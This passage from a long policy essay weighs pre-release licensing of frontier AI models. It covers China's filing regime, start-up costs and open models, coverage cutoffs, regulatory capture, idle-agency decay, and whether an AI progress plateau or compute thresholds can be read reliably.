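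According to Qian's *China’s AI Landscape*, review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a product that deploys an existing one. Baidu was much faster, releasing its Ernie Bot 16 days after the rules took effect, according to Hogue-Spears's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Hogue-Spears thinks published requirements speed up companies that prepare for them. That may be so, but Baidu had presumably also been talking to officials for months, which would have been harder for a start-up.

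ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that online vendors quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle the approval paperwork for its writer, who was posing as a student start-up. The start-up would have faced the same requirements as Alibaba, including a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. The fees did not cover the work of making the model pass. If the regulator rejected the application, the company might have to start again and wait up to a year to launch.

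For a company with little cash, the months of waiting are a bigger problem than the fee. Vague requirements have made the wait worse. ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* cites an employee who was in contact with regulators almost three times a week. Some local governments help by paying companies that file successfully. Qian found one-time rewards of up to 5 million yuan (about $715,000), over 60 times the highest vendor quote, although many schemes are open only to certain companies.

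China gained 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. Most of them cannot have trained and filed a model of their own, so the figure mainly shows that approval has not stopped businesses that use models from starting up. Pi and colleagues found that 76% of the 3,787 organisations in the separate algorithm register had a single entry in November 2025, and infer that most participants are small. That inference seems weak, because DeepSeek had only two entries. The official lists also include only successful filings, so nobody outside the government can count the start-ups that gave up.

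China's experience suggests that new companies can enter quickly under a pre-release approval regime if reviews are cheap and many products can share one approved model. Keeping a frontier safety licence cheap would be much harder. Chinese officials mainly check political content, which they can do by asking a model questions. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the government does not seem to screen releases for hacking or biological capabilities, and in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open model, apparently without close scrutiny.

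Companies also rarely file again when they update a model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Testing every major update for dangerous abilities would burden both the regulator and developers far more. One lawyer told Bit Wise that China's regulator was struggling to keep up with applications in 2024, when it had approved fewer than 200 models.

### Would licensing work, and what would it do to open models?

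Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licensing would concentrate the industry without stopping dangerous developers. Someone who means harm can train a model without a licence. To catch them, a government would have to monitor data centres, and more of them, in more countries, as training got cheaper. Writing in 2023, they estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. At the rental prices they list, the cost would be between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range. They conclude that licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most.

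Even a few years could matter a lot, though. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, even one year gives companies time to fix many of them before criminals have an equivalent model. Falcon was also some way behind the leading models of 2023. The cost argument is strong against a licence meant to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach forever, but much weaker against one that applies only to the most advanced models at any given time.

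They can argue both that a licensing law is unenforceable and that it reduces competition, because honest start-ups have offices, investors and lawyers, and will obey a law that a criminal group ignores. In the Brookings essay, Wheeler recalls shutting down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects unlicensed AI to be just as easy to set up with open models. The comparison works for small models but less well for the largest ones, which need far more hardware than fits in an attic.

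Concentration creates its own risks, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. If thousands of products use the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them. If all employers screen applicants with the same model, someone it scores badly may get no interviews anywhere. And the few companies that supply most chatbots would have great influence over what people read and can say. A regulator that approves models one at a time could easily miss these problems, because each model may be safe by itself. However, high training costs already limit the number of suppliers, so only the further concentration that licensing causes counts against it.

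Access to open models may matter more to most start-ups than the licence fee. A company can build a product on published weights for a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model. If a regulator blocks such releases, or requires safeguards that only a company controlling its own servers can provide, the start-up loses its cheapest route into the market even if the law exempts it from licensing. Approval can also help start-ups. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies can reduce their own compliance work by building on open models that have already passed review.

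Open-weight releases help new entrants most, but they cannot be undone, so they are also the releases for which prior review makes the most sense. Carefully written rules can reduce this conflict, for example by letting developers publish weights without approval below some level of measured danger, but cannot remove it.

### Can a law cover only the largest developers?

The usual reply to the critics is that a law can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 already exempts them from its main transparency duties. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have some obligations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework. For a company at that cutoff, the $10 million burden assumed earlier would be 2% of revenue.

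Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They think five to ten American firms work at the frontier. They compare AI to banking, where products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the company can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators would also not have to decide which updates count as a new model, or rely on compute thresholds that can miss capable models. They could deal with problems that no model test would reveal, such as poor protection of trade secrets or employees who might sabotage safety systems.

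Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try to evade the rule by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and this kind of evasion would be hard to hide with so few firms at the frontier. They do not say whether covered companies should need a licence. Their approach could support requirements ranging from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

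Revenue and spending cutoffs would treat some entrants very differently. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling anything. A revenue cutoff would exempt it however dangerous its model was, while a spending cutoff would cover it once it spent enough. The spending cutoff seems clearly better for safety, but it also covers the well-funded newcomers most likely to force the leaders to cut prices. Those companies could easily afford $10 million, which is at most 1% of what they spend. Delay and the risk of refusal would hurt them far more, because they have no older models to sell while they wait.

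Any cutoff also gives a company just below it a reason to stay there, or to sell itself to a larger firm that already has a compliance department. A legislature could weaken these incentives by phasing duties in. The FDA similarly charges small medical device companies a quarter of the normal fee for most high-risk applications, and waives the fee for the first application from a company with sales of up to $30 million. But lower fees do not shorten the wait or pay for the tests, so a phased AI law would also need to start small companies on simpler reviews.

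With those adjustments, limiting coverage answers most of the objection about direct costs to start-ups, but it may leave out some dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that models well behind the frontier could one day help people make biological weapons, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate such models.

A long plateau would make this problem harder to avoid, because smaller companies could match the leaders while staying under the cutoff. If progress had stopped before models became dangerous, exempting these companies would do no harm, but there would also be little benefit in reviewing the leaders. If it had stopped afterwards, exempt companies could soon be selling models as dangerous as those under review. The legislature would then have to extend licensing to the companies it had meant to spare, or accept that a developer could avoid review by keeping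 its costs low.

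## What happens to a regulator with little to decide?

A legislature could license exactly the right companies and still end up with a bad regulator. During a plateau, the licensing agency might go years without a difficult decision. In that time, the companies it oversees may begin to steer it, its officials may look for new things to regulate, or it may decline so much that it is useless when a dangerous model appears.

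### How companies come to steer their regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of the theory of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Only a government can legally keep competitors out of a market, and companies can offer politicians votes and money in return. A few firms gain a lot from a favourable rule, while millions of customers share the cost and each loses too little to make a fight worthwhile. Stigler tested the theory against the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, as did states where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

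The political scientist Marver Bernstein had already described how the danger grows once people stop watching an agency. *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) divides the life of a regulatory commission into four stages:

1. **Gestation.** Public anger about an abuse builds for years, until the legislature passes a law.
2. **Youth.** The new commission is keen but inexperienced, and it faces companies with good lawyers. Its supporters think they have won and move on.
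3. **Maturity.** With few allies left, officials avoid conflict and come to value good relations with the industry.
4. **Old age.** The commission mainly protects existing companies, and legislators see little reason to fund it, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

An AI regulator that opened early might go straight to Bernstein's third stage. The commissions he studied began by fighting a real abuse, such as unfair railway rates. Officials with nothing to refuse would have no such fight, and would learn the job mostly from the companies' own documents and briefings.

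Some agencies have broken the pattern. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected the big airlines for decades, is a standard example of capture, but in the late 1970s two of its chairmen, John Robson and Alfred Kahn, campaigned to deregulate air travel against the wishes of most of those airlines.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that companies tend to win over time because they have more resources than the general public and care more about the outcome. It adds that fast innovation, concentrated resources and a regulator that knows less than the industry all make regulatory capture more likely. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* attributes much of the problem to a shortage of expertise, because lawmakers who lack it turn to the companies they mean to regulate.

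A plateau would both raise and lower the risk of capture. Journalists and voters would lose interest, which would favour the companies. But knowledge of how to build and test frontier models would spread to universities, start-ups and former employees, so officials would have more independent people to ask. The risk is therefore probably highest early in a plateau, when attention has already fallen and the leading developers still know far more than anyone else.

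### What would prove capture?

People accuse regulators of capture far more often than they prove it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding standard of proof. An accuser should first say what the public interest requires, in enough detail for others to dispute it, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry sought this shift and plausibly caused it. Showing that a rule happens to suit large companies is not enough.

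Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which the public still gains something from regulation, from strong capture, in which it would be better off with none. This gives a reason to close an agency under strong capture but repair one under weak capture. They point out that companies often use their influence to weaken rules, whereas Stigler had concentrated on companies that want strict rules to keep competitors out.

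Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, applied a similar definition to AI. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They showed the interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | Example |
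|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling legislators that regulation would hand the AI race to China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Paying for research centres, or supplying computing power |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to executives as technical experts |
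| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm funding candidates who oppose AI rules |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence companies had. Most of them feared weak rules, or none at all. The use of regulation to hold back competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews, and two of those three interviewees doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet found a way to make money and so had nothing to protect. That reason is weaker now, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The other said barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars, an argument that would weaken during a long plateau.

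The study is good evidence of which channels exist, but weaker evidence of how much each one changes policy, because it records opinions and Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. It also predates almost all enforcement of AI rules.

The interviewees disagreed about the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry. One compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when few credible experts had no ties to the industry. Another expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. If so, an idle agency would be especially at risk of losing staff to them, since its officials would have valuable contacts and little reason to stay.

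### Sacks's charge against Amodei

The best-known accusation of capture in AI comes from David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack perplexing. The following August, Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

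Sacks repeated the charge at the end of November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include compulsory testing and let the government block dangerous models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan could not work for the many small custom models businesses are building.

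Sacks is right that fixed costs burden start-ups more. But a company's support for a rule does not show that the rule benefits the company. In reply to the August attack, Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He cited the revenue and spending cutoffs in the laws Anthropic has backed. According to The Code, a newsletter that reproduced the post, he also said Anthropic wants tougher government tests for frontier models than for those behind the frontier. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute how well the cutoffs protect them.

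Two parts of Amodei's November plan are hard to explain as self-interest. A company that wanted to write its own rules would normally ask for a national law that overrode stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if it complied. In the passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability.

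Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for slowing it down. A limit on the most advanced models would let competitors catch up with Anthropic, but it could also stop them from overtaking it.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, nobody can yet show capture here, because no policy has changed. Sacks is making a prediction about a law that Congress has not written. Once there is a bill, readers could test his prediction by checking who has to pay, who is exempt, and whether the requirements assume methods that only a few companies use. If the bill covered small custom models, Sacks would be largely right about the cost. Exempting them would leave out models that some safety advocates consider dangerous because users can easily remove their safeguards.

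Some critics of Anthropic do not share Sacks's dislike of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big companies don't need to capture rules they created. The distinction matters because an independent agency cannot do much about a law that companies drafted, so legislators need their own technical advisers.

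Refusing to create a regulator would not remove the companies' influence either. In June 2026 officials were making decisions about AI models through "improvised channels", according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Outsiders find it harder to detect capture in private talks than in an agency that publishes its rules and reasons. Anthropic negotiated the return of its models that summer, and now calls the arrangement a possible "template", according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group.

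Sacks faces the same accusation himself. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered federal policy to the industry's benefit. That is a campaign group's view and would have to meet the same standard of proof. But his alternative does leave companies in charge. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that in September he put responsibility for safety on developers, which is close to the outcome most of Wei's interviewees feared.

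### Would an idle agency look for work?

Economists have long suspected that officials want bigger agencies. In 1971 William Niskanen modelled a bureau chief who tries to maximise the budget because pay, prestige and power tend to grow with it. If the model is right, an agency that has finished its work, or never had much, would look for more.

The Rural Electrification Administration is a mild example. Congress made it permanent in 1936, when about one American farm in ten had electricity. By the early 1950s about nine in ten did, but the agency had already taken on a second job, lending money for rural telephones. Its successor now lends for broadband. Both are useful, so a wider mission is not necessarily bad. Not all agencies want to grow, either. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that many prefer to guard their independence, and described how J. Edgar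 Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades.

An AI regulator could expand without asking Congress if the law let it decide which models to cover. Winter and Bullock recommend this because an agency can revise its definition of a frontier model much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They accept that this has drawbacks and suggest that legislators limit what they delegate. The flexibility is valuable when AI is changing quickly, but in a plateau it would mainly let officials bring smaller developers under review when the large ones no longer provided enough work.

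Winter and Bullock discuss a broader version of this worry, that "giving regulators hammers" might lead them to "hallucinate nails". They admit they cannot promise that nobody will abuse new powers, but they think it short-sighted to keep regulators weak on purpose. They would rely on elected politicians in Congress and the White House in the United States, and in parliament in the EU, to supervise regulators. They also argue that most of what they propose, such as hiring experts and testing models, is hard to abuse.

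A related objection is that an agency can act faster if it skips public consultation, or if the legislature lets it write the rules, but voters then have less say. The US Supreme Court has recently limited how far legislators can delegate rule-making for this reason. Winter and Bullock agree that democratic legitimacy matters more in AI than elsewhere, because powerful AI could itself weaken democracy. But they argue that an unprepared government might do something far less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a secret crash programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted such a project.

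They take the concentration of power even more seriously. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. To them, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime to punish an American company over a contract, yet a president might need those same powers in a real emergency. One safeguard they suggest is to let governments use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

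These answers are fairly convincing for testing and hiring, but not for the power to refuse approval. White House supervision does not protect against abuse that the White House directs. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) observes that AI proposals rarely address the possibility that the regulator is the threat. Congress is more independent but slower. In the Fable case, the official in charge of export controls testified only after his department had lifted them.

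Congressional supervision also works unevenly. In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared it to a fire alarm because legislators mostly wait for complaints instead of looking for problems themselves. Companies will complain if an idle AI regulator is too strict, so Congress would probably hear about unnecessary expansion. Almost nobody would complain if the regulator became too friendly with the industry, because nobody would be harmed until something went wrong. Relying on Congress may therefore limit expansion but do little about capture.

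Winter and Bullock are right, though, that a government short of experts can still do harm. Cutting the budget for testers would have left officials with the export power they used against Fable, but with even less reliable information.

### How do idle agencies decay?

Decay may be the most likely of these failures, because it needs no bad intentions. Even a well-judged investment in readiness will usually look like a waste of money in hindsight. In the earlier worked example, standing capacity was easily worth its cost, yet the agency had about an 82% chance of going its first ten years without an emergency. If a plateau cut the yearly chance of an emergency from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one would rise to 95%.

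Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Over 23 years, the office had produced around 750 studies advising legislators on subjects from nuclear waste to computer security. It cost about $22 million a year. A new Republican majority had promised to shrink Congress's staff, and some members considered the office slow, redundant or biased towards Democrats. Congress withdrew the office's funding but never repealed the law that created it, so the legal authority survived without anyone to use it. Attempts to revive the office have failed, although another congressional agency expanded its technology team in 2019 to do some of the same work.

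The office had no power over companies, so its closure is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a regulator. Still, it shows that a small budget does not protect an agency. Few voters would notice the loss of a body that helped legislators avoid mistakes, and legislators could present closing it as a way to save money.

Pandemic preparations decayed more gradually. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments $940 million for emergencies in the 2002 budget. By 2019 the annual funding had fallen to about $675 million, before adjusting for inflation. The national stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and successive governments never fully replaced them. It held about 12 million when Covid-19 arrived. In 2018 the White House folded its pandemic office into a larger team, though former officials disagree about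 whether that made a difference.

False alarms can speed up a regulator's decay. In 1976 American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 flu, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but a small number of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness. The government stopped the programme that December, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job within months. The officials' decision may have been reasonable, but they had no way to prove it. An AI regulator that delayed several models and then found nothing wrong with any of them would have the same difficulty.

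Decay does not even require a quiet period. CAISI's troubles in 2026 came while AI was advancing faster than ever.

How a weakened agency affects developers depends on the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a scheme in which CAISI must test each frontier model but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. This rule has force only if CAISI has enough staff to meet its deadlines, so the tests would become a formality if staff left during a plateau. If the law instead required the agency's consent, the same loss of staff would create a queue of models awaiting approval. Legislators might then abolish the requirement to clear the queue, shortly before it was needed.

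Public opinion offers some protection against decay. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans, including 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Another 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey published that April, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried that it would go too far.

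Both surveys predate the events of 2026, which have probably increased support for regulation. But people who tell a pollster they favour safety rules do not necessarily want licences, and may not care enough to defend an agency's budget. Most Americans presumably favoured pandemic preparedness in 2019. Broad but shallow support can get a law passed after a scare, then leave the agency with few defenders in later budget rounds.

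### Keeping an underused agency fit for work

Most remedies help with one of these problems at some risk of worsening another.

| Remedy | Capture | Expansion | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful duties in the present | Helps if staff gather their own evidence | Can make it worse | Helps |
| A fixed levy in place of approval fees | Helps | Helps | Helps, unless politicians block the money |
| Outside review | Helps if the reviewers are independent | Helps | Exposes it early |
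| Expiry dates | Give companies a date to lobby for | Help | Can make it worse |

American fire departments are a good model for a regulator with little to decide, because they stay busy between fires. Only about 4% of their calls are fires, while nearly two-thirds are medical. The medical work keeps crews staffed and popular, though it does not replace fire drills. Winter and Bullock similarly see collecting reports and testing current models as practice for officials, as well as a source of information. An AI agency could also investigate incidents or test models that other parts of government want to buy.

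Everyday work can crowd out the rare catastrophe the agency was meant to prevent. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991. If managers reward results but can measure only some tasks, effort moves to those tasks. A regulator could put 5,000 resolved complaints about fake videos in its annual report, but it would have no such figure for a year spent improving a test for biological weapons skills.

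Many people drew this lesson from the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an explosion on an oil rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous spill. The Minerals Management Service had both regulated offshore safety and collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies, and critics said it had put revenue first. The government broke up the agency. But in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan argues that the agency had largely followed the wishes of politicians and the public, who wanted more oil. If Carrigan is right, separating the two jobs earlier might not have prevented the accident.

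Some people have the opposite worry, that a focus on catastrophe would crowd out work on present harms. Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and one described a "battle for the soul" of it. A legislature can reduce this conflict by giving the regulator duties that use the same skills it would need in an emergency. Testing how well ordinary models can hack uses those skills, unlike checking the labels on AI-generated pictures. A separate team and budget for catastrophic risks would also help, provided managers could not move its staff to other work whenever complaints piled up.

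Charging a fee for each approval is probably the worst way to fund an idle regulator. If applications stopped, the agency would lose its income or have to extend its rules to more companies. With only five applicants a year, one company could cut the budget by a fifth by not applying.

Fees can also come with conditions. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its reviews. Carpenter and two co-authors reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the analysis.

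A levy on large developers, set at a fixed rate in law and owed whether or not they applied for anything, would avoid most of this. At Anthropic's August rate of revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise $65 million a year from that company alone. IFP thought CAISI could carry out all its tasks for $84 million. But no funding arrangement is completely safe from politics. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the central bank to shield it from annual budget fights, then in 2025 cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

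Wei and colleagues recommend watchdogs, public advocates, independent checks on draft rules, technical staff inside government and research funding from outside the industry. They also suggest disclosure of lobbying and stricter limits on moves between government and companies, but most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure would achieve much. Strict limits on later employment could deter the experts an agency most needs from joining. Companies can also influence outside reviewers, particularly auditors who depend on them for work.

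Reviewers of an idle agency should check whether it could do its job tomorrow. Paperwork is a poor guide to this. In October 2019 an international index ranked the United States first of 195 countries for epidemic readiness, yet the country struggled to contain COVID-19 months later. Reviewers would learn more from a surprise exercise. They could give the agency an unfamiliar model with a hidden dangerous capability, then publish how long officials took to find the capability and whether their decision would have survived an appeal.

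A law that lapses unless the legislature renews it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep it. This has worked at least once, when the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed on schedule at the end of 1984. The wider record is less encouraging. Dozens of American states adopted regular "sunset" reviews of their agencies in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but several later dropped them because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

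Expiry dates would also make it harder to recruit experts, who may not leave a good job for an agency that could disappear in three years. Congress passes so few laws that an approval rule could lapse during a calm year and still be missing when AI began to advance again. A sensible compromise is to put an expiry date on the approval rule but not on the testing staff. If the legislature let the rule lapse, the government would still have people who could tell when it was needed again.

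## Could anyone tell that a plateau had begun, or would last?

The case against idle approval regimes is strongest during a long plateau, when reviews achieve little and do the most to keep out competitors. A government can act on that argument only if it can tell that a plateau has begun and has some reason to expect it to last. AI progress as a whole was speeding up in late 2024, when many people thought a plateau was starting. They were largely right that one source of progress had slowed.

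### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing things well, such as solving a problem correctly. Until 2024, most gains came from pretraining larger models on more text, and developers could forecast roughly how much better the next model would be.

Then news organisations reported that the latest big pretraining runs had disappointed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that a shortage was not expected so soon. One estimate put the world's supply at about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and leading models seemed to use only about 15 trillion.

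Nicholas Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, did not predict that AI would stop improving. He asked what would happen if pretraining stalled while other methods kept working. He calls the most that a company can achieve through pretraining alone the "pretraining frontier", and expects a stall there to have two effects:

- **More competitors.** The leaders would no longer need so many of the scarce chips used for pretraining, so newcomers could buy them and catch up. Researchers might also leave to start their own companies.
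- **Less warning.** Further progress would depend on breakthroughs, which are harder to forecast than the results of a larger training run. Regulators could no longer see the next advance coming by watching who was buying chips.

A slowdown of this kind would make a regulator's job harder, whereas critics of idle regimes expect nearly the opposite. Caputo also considers a complete stall and thinks existing laws would still work because there would be few new frontiers to govern. That is probably right, but the critics object to what such laws would cost in the meantime.

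### What happened next

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says models usually reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. It therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4o scored 128.8 fourteen months later, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By December its o1 model had scored 142.7. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, several months before most of the reports of a plateau.

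The record kept rising. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, against a previous high of 169. (Epoch had changed its method a week earlier, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the older ones.)

OpenAI's figures show how pretraining could stall while models kept improving. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models since 2022. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The table lists some of those figures alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the index, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

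| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss of OpenAI's models, apart from GPT-4.5, hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, mostly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 but was less capable.

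Pretraining did not stay stuck either. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, as Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a two-year stall ended within months, for reasons nobody could have inferred from the curve beforehand.

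Even the overall speed-up has more than one possible explanation. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research, but it could instead come from a switch to reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. The difference matters for predicting future progress because a switch to a new method happens once, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep doing so.

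If a government had closed its testing institute in January 2025 because of reports that AI progress had stalled, it would have had about 15 months before Anthropic announced Mythos. By the earlier estimates, passing a new statute and writing the detailed rules under it would have taken at least 13 of those months, even if rushed.

### Why a compute threshold can miss the frontier

Many AI laws define frontier models by a compute threshold. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single training run.

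California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count covers the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic indicating that the company's figure also includes these stages, so most of the year's Claude models seem to fall outside the definition.

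The law still covers Anthropic, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". But the duties to publish a report on each new model and to tell the state about serious incidents apply only to frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

The gap may be smaller than it sounds. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so it would still be true if the Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10^26 operations. The state laws would then cover Anthropic's best models and miss some of those just behind them. Outsiders cannot check, because developers rarely publish how many operations their models used.

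The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. The Act's preamble also counts computing power used to generate artificial training data, which the Californian definition does not mention. The European rule should therefore miss fewer capable models than California's. Caputo doubts that the flexibility will help much in practice, because an office with limited staff will rely on the threshold.

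Thresholds become outdated because developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains amount to a reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's order adopted that threshold, would take about 1.5 × 10^25 by late 2026 and less than 10^25 by the middle of 2027.

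Those experiments were ten million times smaller than a 10^26 run and left out reinforcement learning, so the dates are only a guide. Kaplan's account suggests efficiency at the frontier has improved faster.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the higher figure had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, and that the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). David Sacks objects that a bill using the lower figure would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A cutoff low enough to catch a leading developer that uses compute efficiently will in time catch many ordinary companies, unless the law also exempts them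 by revenue or spending.

The size of training runs is also a poor indicator of a plateau. An official who tracked only this measure at Anthropic in 2026 could have concluded that the company had stopped making progress.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government could wrongly declare a plateau and dismantle its safeguards just before they are needed. Or it could keep an emergency regime going through a real plateau, at a cost that is modest each year but has no obvious end. The first mistake would become obvious at the next big advance, but the second might never be noticed, because nobody can count the companies that the regime kept from starting.

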